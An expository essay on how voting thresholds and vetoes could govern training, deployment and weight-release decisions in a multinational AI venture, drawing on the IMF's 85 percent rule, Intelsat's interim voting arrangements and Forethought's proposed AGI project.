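# Vetoes and supermajority thresholds over training and deployment decisions in a multinational AI venture

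## What a joint AI venture would vote on, and how a voting rule creates a veto

A multinational AI venture is a project in which several states jointly fund, govern and own the development of advanced AI. Researchers have published several designs for one. For a hesitant member, the most important decision-making rule may be the one that determines who can block a decision. A veto is the power of one member or body to do so alone. Some charters grant it to particular states, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. In other organisations, a member can have a veto because it holds enough votes to keep a proposal from reaching the required majority. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half.

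The published designs differ over who would take part and who would lead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concentration of computing power. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The paper proposes that "bridge powers" pool their resources, meaning states that have their own researchers, data and computers but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors come from Oxford, the Quebec institute Mila, KAIST in South Korea, RWTH Aachen and elsewhere. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought describes as work in progress, contains a plan in which the United States leads and its partners influence a small number of decisions. AGI, or artificial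 general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Both designs are proposals. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that multinational frontier AI development had no direct precedent. They mention one existing effort with similar goals, the Trillion Parameter Consortium, but its partners are supercomputing centres and research laboratories. Their blueprint contains no voting rule. It calls for rapid decisions, warns against "lengthy consensus processes", and recommends that member states oversee an appointed leadership with freedom to run operations. It leaves open how much the leadership could decide without a vote of the members.

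### Three decisions and how far each can be reversed

Members are most likely to want a veto over decisions to train a larger model, let people use it, or hand over copies of it.

The venture's scaling decision is whether to approve a frontier training run, meaning one at or beyond the largest scale that developers have used so far. This is also a spending decision. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion, though they advise caution with these estimates. A member that fears the model and a member that objects to the cost may therefore vote the same way. The venture can stop a run halfway, or finish it and then lock away or delete the model, but it cannot recover the money spent or make its staff forget the methods they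 used. Frontier developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, and the venture cannot reverse a leak of those secrets or the theft of a copy of the model.

Deployment means letting people or organisations use a model while the venture keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Since users reach the model only through the venture's computers, the venture can restrict or end their access. But it can't undo what they have already done with the model, and even a short deployment of a sufficiently capable model could cause irreversible harm. Withdrawal also becomes harder politically as firms and ministries build on the service. Abecassis and colleagues want a venture partly because a foreign supplier can restrict, degrade or cut off the AI a country relies on. If the venture suspended a widely used model, it would cut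 off its own members in the same way.

The third decision is who gets the model's weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model. Weight sharing gives copies to members. To undo it, every member would have to delete every copy and believe that the others had done the same. Weight release gives copies to the public and cannot be undone. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration, but they leave the choice to the founders, who might license the models, deploy them centrally, release them openly or combine these options. They expect national security agencies to resist open release as open models approach dangerous capabilities.

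A member that holds its own copy of the model can publish it without asking for a vote. Unless a technical lock prevents this, a veto over release has little force once the venture has voted to share copies with its members.

Members can usually revisit a refusal more easily than an approval, since they can meet again next month. But refusing a training run can also have lasting consequences, because the venture may not recover the time it loses to a rival.

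### How a threshold produces a veto

Suppose that a proposal passes only if it receives at least a share *q* of all votes. If one member with a share *v* votes against it and everyone else votes in favour, the proposal receives 1 − *v* of the votes and fails if 1 − *v* is smaller than *q*. Any member with more than 1 − *q* of the votes therefore has a veto, even if the charter does not mention one. Certain decisions in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States is the only country that can block them alone, because no other country holds more than 15 percent.

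A venture might have 100 votes split among five members, with 40 for A, 20 for B, 15 each for C and D, and 10 for E. If each member votes for or against, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of votes.

| Votes needed to pass | Members that can block alone | Ways to vote that pass, out of 32 | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | None | 15 | 47% |
| At least two-thirds | A | 9 | 28% |
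| At least 85 percent | A and B | 4 | 12.5% |
| All (unanimity) | A, B, C, D and E | 1 | 3% |

Under a simple majority, two of the 32 possible combinations of yes and no votes are 50–50 ties, with A and E on one side and B, C and D on the other. The other 30 form pairs in which every member's vote is reversed. One combination in each pair passes, so 15 pass in total. At two-thirds, nothing passes without A, because the other four members hold only 60 of the 100 votes. At 85 percent, a proposal needs A, B and at least two of the other three.

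C and D each have exactly 15 votes, just short of a veto at 85 percent. If C alone objects, the others still have the 85 votes needed to pass the proposal. If the founders had written "more than 85 percent", C and D could each block it. The treatment of abstentions also affects who can block a decision. Unanimity requires every member to agree, though some charters let members abstain without stopping a decision. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member objects.

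The last column of the table shows a measure of a body's power to act that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971. In the example, it falls from 15/32 under a simple majority to 1/32 under unanimity. The measure describes the voting rule and does not predict how often proposals will pass, because it treats all 32 ways the members can vote as equally likely. In practice, members vote with their allies, and sponsors redraft a proposal until it can pass. A body with a low score may still pass many proposals if its members mostly agree.

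Coleman also measured a single member's power to block, as the share of passing votes that the member could defeat by changing sides. At two-thirds, A scores nine out of nine, B five, C and D three each, and E one. At 85 percent, A and B each score four out of four, while C, D and E each score two out of four. At that threshold, A has no more power to block than B despite having twice as many votes, and E has as much with 10 votes as C has with 15. A state bargaining over its contribution would benefit from calculating these figures first, since another few billion dollars may buy it no more power to block.

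Members without a veto can still block a proposal together if withholding their votes keeps it below the threshold. Such a group is called a blocking minority. At a two-thirds threshold, B could form one with either C or D.

Whether a member has a veto depends as much on the size of the membership as on the threshold. If a sixth state joined the example with 40 votes, B's share would drop to about 14 percent and it would lose its veto at 85 percent, while the new member would gain one. If five members have equal votes, each holds 20 percent and an 85 percent rule requires unanimity, but with seven equal members each holds about 14 percent and none can block alone.

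Founders can also adopt rules that make it harder or easier for a few members to block a decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, gives an example of each. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need the support of states with 65 percent of the population, but at least four states must vote against a proposal to block it under this requirement, so the three largest cannot do so alone. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, makes blocking easier. Its Council has separate chambers for groups such as large consumers and exporters of minerals, and a majority against a proposal in any one chamber defeats it. Three of these chambers have only four members, so three states can defeat a proposal.

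### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing a vote

Members might accept a rule that makes action difficult because it protects them from actions they would regret. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe this trade-off with two curves in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In a group of *N* people, let *n* be the number who must agree before the group acts. External costs, *C*(*n*), are what one person expects to lose through the actions of others. They fall as *n* rises and reach zero at unanimity, because each person can then veto any action that would harm them. Decision-making costs, *D*(*n*), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value lost when bargaining fails. They rise with *n*. The best rule for that person is the one that minimizes *C*(*n*) + *D*(*n*).

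The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise most steeply near unanimity, as the five-member example shows. If B demands too much for its support, A can turn to C and D instead under a two-thirds threshold, but nobody can take B's place at 85 percent. Buchanan and Tullock compare a person in this position to a monopolist selling consent, and they expect that person to gain by holding out.

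At the other extreme, any one person can commit the whole group. In their example, each resident of a town may order repairs to the street outside his house at public expense. Because he weighs the whole benefit against only his small share of the cost, the town spends too much on roads. A similar rule applies to releasing a model once members of a venture hold copies of the weights. Any member can release them on behalf of all, and would bear only part of the harm.

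Buchanan and Tullock think different kinds of decision call for different thresholds. They expect a rational person to insist on near unanimity when a collective decision could strip people of established rights, and they mention zoning boards that need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before changing the permitted use of a plot. For most ordinary public services, a lower threshold will do. The same reasoning supports a stricter rule for releasing an AI model's weights than for a routine deployment. Existing organisations already mix their rules this way. ITER, the fusion project of China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, weights votes by contribution, with about 46 percent for Europe and 9 percent for each of the others. According to Forethought, however, it requires unanimity for the budget, the choice of director-general and the admission of new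 members.

However, the theory fits a venture of states imperfectly. Buchanan and Tullock's curves describe people who cannot tell in advance whose agreement will be decisive, but the founders of an AI venture will know who pays the most. In the example, a two-thirds rule already lets A block anything, while four of the nine combinations of members that can pass a proposal leave out E. A therefore has little reason to accept the extra time and effort that unanimity takes, but E may have good reason to. The two could disagree about the threshold even if they agreed about the dangers of the model. Unanimity also protects a member only from the venture's own decisions, not from AI that others build in the meantime.

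Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same trade-off to states, and call what a state loses when others outvote it "exploitation costs". They expect groups of similar states to accept lower thresholds, since their members have less to fear from each other. They judge all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, because it is hard to combine efficient decisions with protection for each member's legitimate interests. They think quadratic voting, in which the price of votes rises with the square of the number a member buys, could solve this in theory, but they doubt that states will adopt anything so unfamiliar soon.

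There is some evidence of both problems. Forethought reports a 2022 survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, in which organisations with consensus rules got lower ratings for solving problems. These ratings are delegates' opinions, and organisations that choose consensus may have harder problems to solve. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) studies institutions in which larger contributions buy more votes. About 70 percent of the payments from the World Bank's main lending arm went to countries that align with the G7, a group of large rich democracies, although the aligned countries have only 52 percent of the developing world's population. Druschke and Nievas present this as a systematic pattern but don't claim that it is strictly causal. Access to AI models differs from lending, but if a venture gave out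 votes in proportion to money, its largest contributors would be similarly tempted to favour countries aligned with them when deciding who gets access first.

Votes need not depend on contributions, though. Abecassis and colleagues recommend CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for proportional cost-sharing and collaborative governance. CERN gives each member state one vote, regardless of how much it pays.

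### How common each rule is

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 45 percent chose majority voting with equal votes, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. The paper classifies each organisation by the rule its highest body uses for ordinary business, and counts both a simple majority and a three-quarters majority as "majority". It classifies the IMF as weighted, a category that does not show the American veto. The figures therefore do not measure how often a high threshold gives somebody the power to block.

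In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation that focuses on security is 48 percentage points more likely to have a unanimity rule, and a bank or fund is 76 points more likely to use weighted voting. The chance of a unanimity rule also falls with size, from roughly one half with about five founding members to about a quarter with 15 and close to zero beyond 40.

An AI venture would share features with several of these groups. It would touch on national security and would probably begin with few members, as organisations that require unanimity often do. But it would also depend on a handful of states for money and computers, as a development bank depends on its main shareholders, and such states tend to ask for extra votes before they join. Precedent therefore does not settle the choice of voting rule, and the data show only what founders agreed to, not how well it worked.

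Many organisations seldom hold formal votes. Blake and Payton argue that voting rules still matter, because states negotiate knowing who would win a vote.

### Five answers

A venture could choose among five arrangements for blocking decisions. The first would give the largest contributor a veto through weighted votes and a high threshold, as in the IMF. The second, which Forethought models on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would keep a veto for the lead state but also require the consent of some allies for the most important decisions. The third, which is more egalitarian, would let every member block decisions, especially proposals to release model weights. The fourth would give blocking power to an independent safety board, whose members would judge a model's risks without representing any of the states that paid for it. The fifth would replace vetoes with a right to opt out, as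 in the European Space Agency, where a state can stay out of an optional programme while the others go ahead.

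## The case for a largest-contributor veto, as in the IMF's 85 percent rule

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. It could supply most of the money, chips and researchers for a joint AI venture, but it also needs one least. Supporters of a veto for the largest contributor therefore expect the United States to stay out of any body that can outvote it on essentials, and they think a venture without it would be too weak to influence how advanced AI develops.

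A state joins if it gains more over working alone than the chance of being outvoted on something vital multiplied by what it would then lose. A state that can build frontier AI by itself gains little by joining, so even a slight risk of losing a vital vote may keep it out. A veto over vital decisions removes that risk. A state with no prospect of building such systems alone gains much more and can tolerate more risk, so it may join without a veto.

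Other members also give up less than it may seem. A veto lets the leading state block the venture's actions but not direct them. Outside the venture, it could train and release whatever it liked without asking anyone.

There is some evidence that smaller states accept such terms. Forethought points out that the United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3 percent and 1 percent of the votes. It also suggests that the United States is not a member of the International Seabed Authority because the Authority would not adopt weighted voting. This example is weaker, since Forethought offers it tentatively and the United States also objected to the rules on mining. CERN, which gives each member one vote, shows that large contributors sometimes accept equality, but no CERN member is as far ahead of the others as the United States is in computing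 power.

### How the threshold reached 85 percent

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, is the best-known body with a largest-contributor veto. Each member's quota, which depends mainly on the size of its economy, determines how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. In 1969 a member had 250 basic votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota. Quotas ranged from $3 million to $5.16 billion, so the smallest members had 280 votes each and the United States had 51,850.

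Delegates drafted the Fund's charter, the Articles of Agreement, at Bretton Woods in July 1944. An amendment needed the consent of three-fifths of the members, together holding four-fifths of the votes. The United States began with roughly 30 percent of the votes, so the others could not amend the charter without it.

The 85 percent majority came later, and its original purpose was to strengthen Europe. In May 1968 the Fund's governors approved the First Amendment, which took effect in July 1969 and created Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that members can exchange for one another's currencies. The United States had about 22 percent of the votes and could already block any decision that needed 80 percent, but the six countries of the European Common Market, with about 16 percent between them, could not. Joseph Gold, the Fund's general counsel, who followed the negotiations from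 inside, explains in *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* (1969) that requiring 85 percent to create or cancel SDRs gave the Europeans an influence comparable to that of the United States. He thought that the dispute, had it persisted, might have been easier to resolve in a new organisation.

The United States needed the higher threshold itself a few years later. In the quota review of 1976, members agreed to double the share of the major oil exporters without reducing the combined share of other developing countries, so the industrial countries had to give up votes. Gold (1976), in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund*, describes the bargain that followed. The United States let its voting share fall from 20.75 to 19.96 percent. In return, the Second Amendment raised the threshold for charter amendments, and for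 every other decision that had needed 80 percent, to 85 percent. Without this change, the United States would have lost its veto over charter amendments, because the other members would have held 80.04 percent of the votes, just enough under the old rule.

The governors approved the Second Amendment in April 1976, and it took effect in 1978. The United States now has about 16.5 percent of the votes. Its share has fallen by almost half since the Fund began, but it has kept its veto because the threshold rose.

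The United States holds only about 1.5 percentage points more of the IMF vote than it needs for a veto. A reform that moved a few points to faster-growing economies could end the veto unless members raised the threshold again. The largest contributor therefore has a reason to resist changes in voting shares even when they would make the organisation fairer. This problem could come up sooner in an AI venture, since a country's share of the world's chips can change faster than its share of the world economy. The founders could give one state a permanent veto by naming it in the charter, but they would then have to defend that veto after the state was no longer the largest contributor.

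### What the veto covers

The Second Amendment reduced the number of different special majorities but greatly increased the number of decisions that need one. The table draws on Gold's account and the IMF's (2016) list of financial decisions.

| Majority | Examples of decisions |
|---|---|
| 85 percent of all votes | Amending the charter (three-fifths of members must also agree); changing quotas; allocating SDRs; selling gold; expelling a member; changing the number of elected directors |
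| 70 percent of all votes | Setting the interest that borrowers pay; setting the interest rate on SDRs; postponing a repayment; suspending a member's voting rights |
| More than half of the votes cast | Everything without a special rule, including ordinary loans and the principles for judging members' exchange-rate policies |

The American veto covers the charter, the distribution of votes and other matters that shape the Fund over the long term, but not loans. The United States needs allies to defeat a loan to a country it dislikes. It also cannot, on its own, stop the Fund from adopting principles for exchange-rate policy, which the Fund then uses to judge all its members, including the United States.

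Gold describes 70 percent as the usual majority for operational decisions that are more than routine, and 85 percent as the one for decisions of greater importance to the monetary system. He admits that no single explanation fits every item on the 85 percent list. In several places the Fund also requires a higher majority to change a general rule than to decide how it applies. Members need 85 percent to change the principle for valuing SDRs, but 70 percent to change the method within that principle. They need 85 percent to change the standard repayment periods, and 70 percent to let a borrower postpone a payment.

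In an ordinary decision, the Fund counts only the votes cast, so an abstaining member leaves the choice to the others. Special majorities are shares of all votes, cast or not, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The United States can therefore block a proposal that needs 85 percent by not voting.

Groups of other countries can also block a decision that needs 85 percent of the vote. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), Japan, Germany and France together have 16.3 percent of quotas. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have 14.8 percent, and adding Indonesia would bring them to 15.8 percent. Vote shares differ slightly from quota shares because of basic votes, but the threshold gives some protection to members other than the largest.

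American influence extends beyond the decisions that the United States can veto. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has pressed both institutions to give up their climate policies, and that he believed they were moving towards the American position. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he asked the Fund to cut lower-value work, and gave the financing from one of its trusts as an example. He needed no veto to make these demands. Countries aligned with the G7 also receive a disproportionate share of World Bank lending, which suggests that large shareholders can influence operations they cannot formally block. A small state that accepts a veto because it covers only structural matters may still face pressure on other decisions.

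### Waiting for Congress

The clearest drawback of the American veto is delay. On 15 December 2010 the Fund's governors adopted a reform that doubled total quotas and moved votes towards emerging economies. It also included a charter amendment that made the whole board elected, ending the right of the five largest members to appoint their own directors (text in Government of Indonesia, *Peraturan Presiden No 89 Tahun 2012*, 2012). The US Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015. It took effect on 26 January 2016 (IMF, *Articles of Agreement*, 2020), more than five years after the governors adopted it. The First Amendment had taken about 14 months and the Second about two years.

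The United States must have voted for the 2010 reform in the Board of Governors, because a quota change cannot reach 85 percent without its vote, so the delay came afterwards. American law requires Congress to authorise any charter amendment and any change in the US quota, according to a White House file on the 1976 reform in the Ford Library. Congress can therefore use the American veto against an agreement that the American government negotiated. Other members may make concessions to win the administration's support and still gain nothing.

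The same thing may be happening again. On 15 December 2023 the governors agreed to increase every member's quota by 50 percent, which requires the consent of members with 85 percent of quotas. The IMF initially gave members until 15 November 2024 to consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had done so, including China, Japan, Germany, India and Russia. The United States had not consented, and the remaining members could not reach 85 percent without its quota share of about 17.4 percent, which would have been enough to close the gap. A second condition, the consent of lenders who provide 90 percent of a standing credit line to the IMF, also depended on the United States.

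The managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in April 2026 that she was optimistic that Congress would approve the quota increase. A month later the Executive Board extended the deadline for the fourth time, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In October Bessent said that the United States remained committed to a Fund financed by quotas, but also that it had sufficient resources.

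The delay has not stopped the Fund from lending. In late 2025 it judged its resources adequate because most of the governments and central banks that lend to it had extended their agreements. Six had not yet finished doing so, which temporarily reduced its lending capacity by about 2 percent. Extending the deadline requires only a majority of the votes cast, so the other members can keep the proposal open indefinitely.

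Members have no stopgap while they wait for votes to be redistributed, because votes, unlike money, cannot be borrowed. The 2023 increase raises every member's quota by the same percentage, so it shifts no voting power, but it has to pass before the next review can begin. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) reports that Brazil wants that review to give emerging economies more votes. Japan still has a slightly larger quota than China, at 6.47 percent against 6.40. Other countries with large shares, not only the United States, are reluctant to give them up, but the United States could veto a redistribution even if every other member agreed to it.

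The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) describes a long-standing demand by civil society groups for double majorities, under which a major decision would need most of the votes and most of the member states. Charter amendments already need both. Double majorities would leave the veto in place but make it harder for rich countries to decide alone. Because they would only give small states more power to block decisions, they would not prevent delays like that of 2010.

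### A veto that members rarely use

Defenders of the IMF rule reply that formal votes are rare, so the veto reassures the largest member and seldom obstructs the others. Under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*, the chair of a governors' meeting can judge the general view without a vote, though any governor can demand one. The Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day, also tries to decide by consensus.

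But the rarity of formal votes is little guide to how much harm the veto does. The United States has held up decisions mainly by delaying its consent after voting in favor. It voted for the 2010 reform but took five years to consent to it, and it voted for the 2023 increase but had still not consented by April 2026. Members may also have dropped proposals because they expected the United States to refuse, and a count of formal votes would not include those.

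Supporters can also point out that the United States has remained in the Fund since 1945, even after it seriously broke the rules on 15 August 1971 by ceasing to exchange other countries' dollars for gold. It did this, according to Gold, because it wished to escape constraints that it had come to find unacceptable. The members eventually rewrote the charter to fit the new conditions. This episode supports the claim that a veto helps to keep the main funder in, but it also shows that having a veto did not make the main funder keep its obligations.

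It is hard to say how much of this loyalty the veto explains. The United States also gains from the Fund's lending to countries in crisis and would have reasons to stay without a veto. In January 2025 it announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, where it had one vote, like every other member. This fits the participation argument, but the United States cited the organisation's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and the size of American payments, not the voting rule. Negotiations over an AI venture would provide better evidence if the leading state rejected an offer without a veto and then accepted one with a veto on otherwise similar terms.

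### Structural and operating decisions in an AI venture

If the founders of an AI venture copied the IMF, changing the charter, expelling a member or altering each state's share would require 85 percent of the votes, while operating decisions would require a simple majority. This division works at the Fund partly because the largest member has only about a sixth of the votes. But if every country joined an AI venture and votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would have 75 percent of them. It could approve any training run or deployment alone, even if the threshold were raised to 70 percent. The other members could block it only on the decisions that require 85 percent.

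To give the largest contributor a veto without control, the founders would have to keep its share of the votes above 15 percent and below one half. They could cap its votes or give every member a large number of basic votes. With 30 percent, it could block any decision that needed 85 percent but would need partners to win any other vote. The contributor might object that it was paying for votes it did not receive, and supporters of the arrangement would have to persuade it that the veto mattered more.

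Founders would also have to decide which AI decisions count as structural. A single IMF loan rarely changes the Fund, but a single frontier training run may use much of a venture's budget and produce a model with dangerous new abilities. A state worried about being outvoted on essentials would probably see training and deployment as the essentials, so a veto limited to the charter might not persuade it to join.

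The Fund's distinction between a general rule and its application may be more useful here. Members could require an 85 percent majority to set a ceiling on the computing power or cost of training runs, and a simple majority to approve each run below it. The largest contributor could then block a jump in scale without having to approve every experiment. However, if the ceiling depended on money from a national legislature, the venture could face delays like those at the Fund. The cost of a leading training run is projected to rise about thirteenfold between 2025 and 2028. If the venture had to wait as long as the Fund did for its 2010 reform, a ceiling set at the start might be far too low for the venture to remain at the frontier.

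For deployment, members could set the safety conditions by an 85 percent majority and then decide by a lower majority whether a model meets them. They should take care in framing withdrawal decisions, because if withdrawal also needed 85 percent, the largest contributor could keep a dangerous model in use by abstaining. Making deployments hard to start and easy to stop would avoid this, but the largest contributor would then have no veto over a shutdown that might harm its own firms and ministries.

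Decisions to share or release model weights are the clearest candidates for the higher threshold. The IMF requires 85 percent of the total vote to sell its gold, which it might not be able to buy back at the same price, and to allocate SDRs, which it can later cancel. Members could never recover weights they had released to the public, so the case for a special majority is stronger than for either IMF decision. A largest-contributor veto would protect the leading state against a vote to give away a model it had mostly paid for.

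The protection that an 85 percent threshold gave the largest contributor's partners would depend on how many votes they had. An ally with 5 percent of the votes would need three others of the same size to stop a release, while the largest contributor could stop one alone.

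## The case for a lead-state veto with allied consent, as in Intelsat

A fixed threshold does little to restrain a leading state that already holds most of the votes. A lead-state veto with allied consent lets the leading state block the most serious decisions, but requires it to win some of its allies' votes to pass them, however many votes it holds itself. The allies can block only as a group, so no single ally can hold up a decision to win an unrelated favour.

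Supporters think both sides could accept these terms. The leading state would keep control of ordinary business and would need at least one other government's agreement only for the most serious steps. Its allies would get a vote, which they would not have if the leading state built advanced AI by itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds that no single country should control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because this could lead to a world dictatorship.

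### Intelsat's interim rules

Forethought's model is Intelsat, which built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. In 1962 the US Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to create the network with other countries. By 1964 the United States had agreed interim terms with 15 European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. Comsat managed the network and cast the American votes. Each member voted in proportion to its share of the costs, which negotiators based on its expected international telephone traffic.

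Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial American share as 60.1 percent and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5 percent. However, the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives an initial share of 61.0 percent, which fits the other rules better. New members together could receive at most 17 percent of the votes, and every existing member's share shrank proportionally. The American share could therefore fall to 0.83 × 61.0 = 50.6 percent, which is still a majority, whereas an initial share of 60.1 percent could have fallen to 49.9 percent.

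The committee that governed Intelsat had to try to reach unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for routine matters, so the United States could win alone. But the United States could not hold a valid meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes.

Fourteen matters needed more support. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, the price of using the network, the terms for new members and Comsat's fee as manager. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The United States had 61 votes, so a proposal needed at least 73.5.

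This rule gave the United States a veto without naming it. If the largest member has a share *v* and the required margin is *a*, a proposal needs *v* + *a*. The others together hold 1 − *v*, so they cannot pass anything without the largest member if *v* is greater than (1 − *a*)/2. With a margin of 12.5 points, any share above 43.75 percent gives it a veto. An ally can block alone only if it holds more than 1 − *v* − *a*. In 1964 that threshold was 26.5 percent, and Britain, the largest ally, had 8.4 percent.

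For some decisions, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. The table shows what would have happened if the United States had voted in favour with various allies and everyone else had refused.

| Allies voting with the United States | Their combined votes | First 60 days (12.5 needed) | After 60 days (8.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | Fails | Fails |
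| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | Fails | Passes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | Fails | Passes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Passes | Passes |

The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. Together the three had 8.5 votes, while the Europeans had 30.5. If every European member refused, the United States and these three had only 69.5 votes, which was four short of the initial requirement but enough after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision the United States wanted, but they could not stop it unless at least one of the three joined them.

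The lower margin applied to only four of the fourteen matters: the choice of satellites, budget items, contracts and launches. It also covered only the project's first phases, up to basic global coverage. A united Europe could initially block decisions on the other ten matters for as long as it liked.

This protection weakened as Intelsat grew, because newcomers' votes also counted towards the fixed margin. Once countries outside Europe had joined with about 4.4 percent of the votes, the United States could get the required 12.5 percent from them, Canada, Australia and Japan, without a single European vote. A rule that requires the consent of some allies therefore guarantees the original allies a say only if their votes are counted separately.

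The members also had some control over the project's size. The agreement assumed a cost of $200 million. If further contributions would take the total above $300 million, a special conference of all the signatories had to consider them before the committee could decide. No member had to pay its share of the extra, but those that covered the unpaid part gained votes. An AI venture could likewise have all its members consider a much more expensive training run before deciding on it.

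### How the rules worked and how the United States lost its veto

According to Forethought, Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously. This suggests that the allies rarely had to use their blocking power, but it doesn't suggest that they had much influence, since a member that expects to lose a vote may agree in exchange for a small concession. In an interview published by COMSAT History, the American official Abbott Washburn recalled that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" in its first six years.

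Intelsat did its job quickly, launching its first satellite in April 1965 and achieving global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Cowhey and Aronson, in *The Great Satellite Shootout*, write that Intelsat and Comsat dominated international satellite communications for two decades before would-be competitors challenged them in 1983. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, remained small.

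Intelsat shows that a project can require allied consent and still move fast. But it was an easy test, because the United States had a large technological lead and no other member could launch a communications satellite. Comsat had already ordered the first satellite before the members signed the agreement. The members were also mostly dividing up contracts, costs and revenue, and it is easier to compromise on those than on whether an AI model is too dangerous to release.

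The interim agreement committed its members to negotiate permanent terms later. Forethought describes this commitment as largely a concession to the Europeans, who expected their bargaining position to improve as the American lead shrank. In October 1967 the United States proposed that Comsat stay on as manager for the time being. It also proposed an annual assembly of all members, which the American briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues* describes as "generally of low key importance".

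The United States had to accept much less. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, limited any one representative on the new board of governors to 40 percent of the votes. It also created two ways to pass a decision of substance when the governors were not unanimous:

- At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it. With 40 percent, the United States needed at least three partners with another 26.7 percent between them.
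- All but three of the governors could approve it, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could therefore overrule the United States.

The United States lost its veto nine years after the first agreement, and from then on it needed the support of at least three other governors to block a decision. An assembly in which each state had one vote also gained power over general policy, and Comsat's management role ended in 1979.

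Forethought thinks the United States accepted this bargain because the early choices mattered most to it. It wanted satellites that could serve developing countries, and it got them. A state that leads in AI might make a similar bargain if it expected its lead to shrink. But if it expected AI to extend its lead, it would have little reason to promise to give up control, and its allies would have little reason to believe the promise. The draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 note postpones permanent terms until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever comes first, and by then the allies might have much less bargaining power.

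### Forethought's plan for AI

The nine founders in Forethought's plan are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought considers essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but is not a founder, because Forethought wants to leave room for China to join later. Taiwan, China, and other countries and companies could buy a share.

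The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that agree not to train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). But the draft treaty in the note's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. This omission could remove the allies' protection altogether, depending on which equity carries votes. The note does not make clear whether the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing would give them votes. Companies might also buy some of the equity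 for sale, and nobody would own all of it at the start.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | What the United States needs to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | Another 14.7 points of equity |
| Founders' shares and the 23 points for sale | 58% | Another 8 points of equity |
| Founders' shares and the 10 reserved points | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Founders' shares only | 78% | Nothing |

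If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other founders together have 67 percent, barely more than two-thirds. The other founders hold about 1.9 percent each on average, so if one of them refused, the total would usually fall below the threshold. That founder could then block a major decision unless states outside the founding group voted in favour. Intelsat's rules gave no single ally this power. But the United States could reach two-thirds without any other founder if outside states supplied the 14.7 points it lacks.

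If only the founders vote, the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the vote. The only check on it is then the requirement that six founders agree. Under the draft treaty there would be no check, so the United States could deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty against the wishes of every other member. The founders could well be the only voters when the venture begins, before other states have bought in, and could remain so if companies bought most of the equity for sale.

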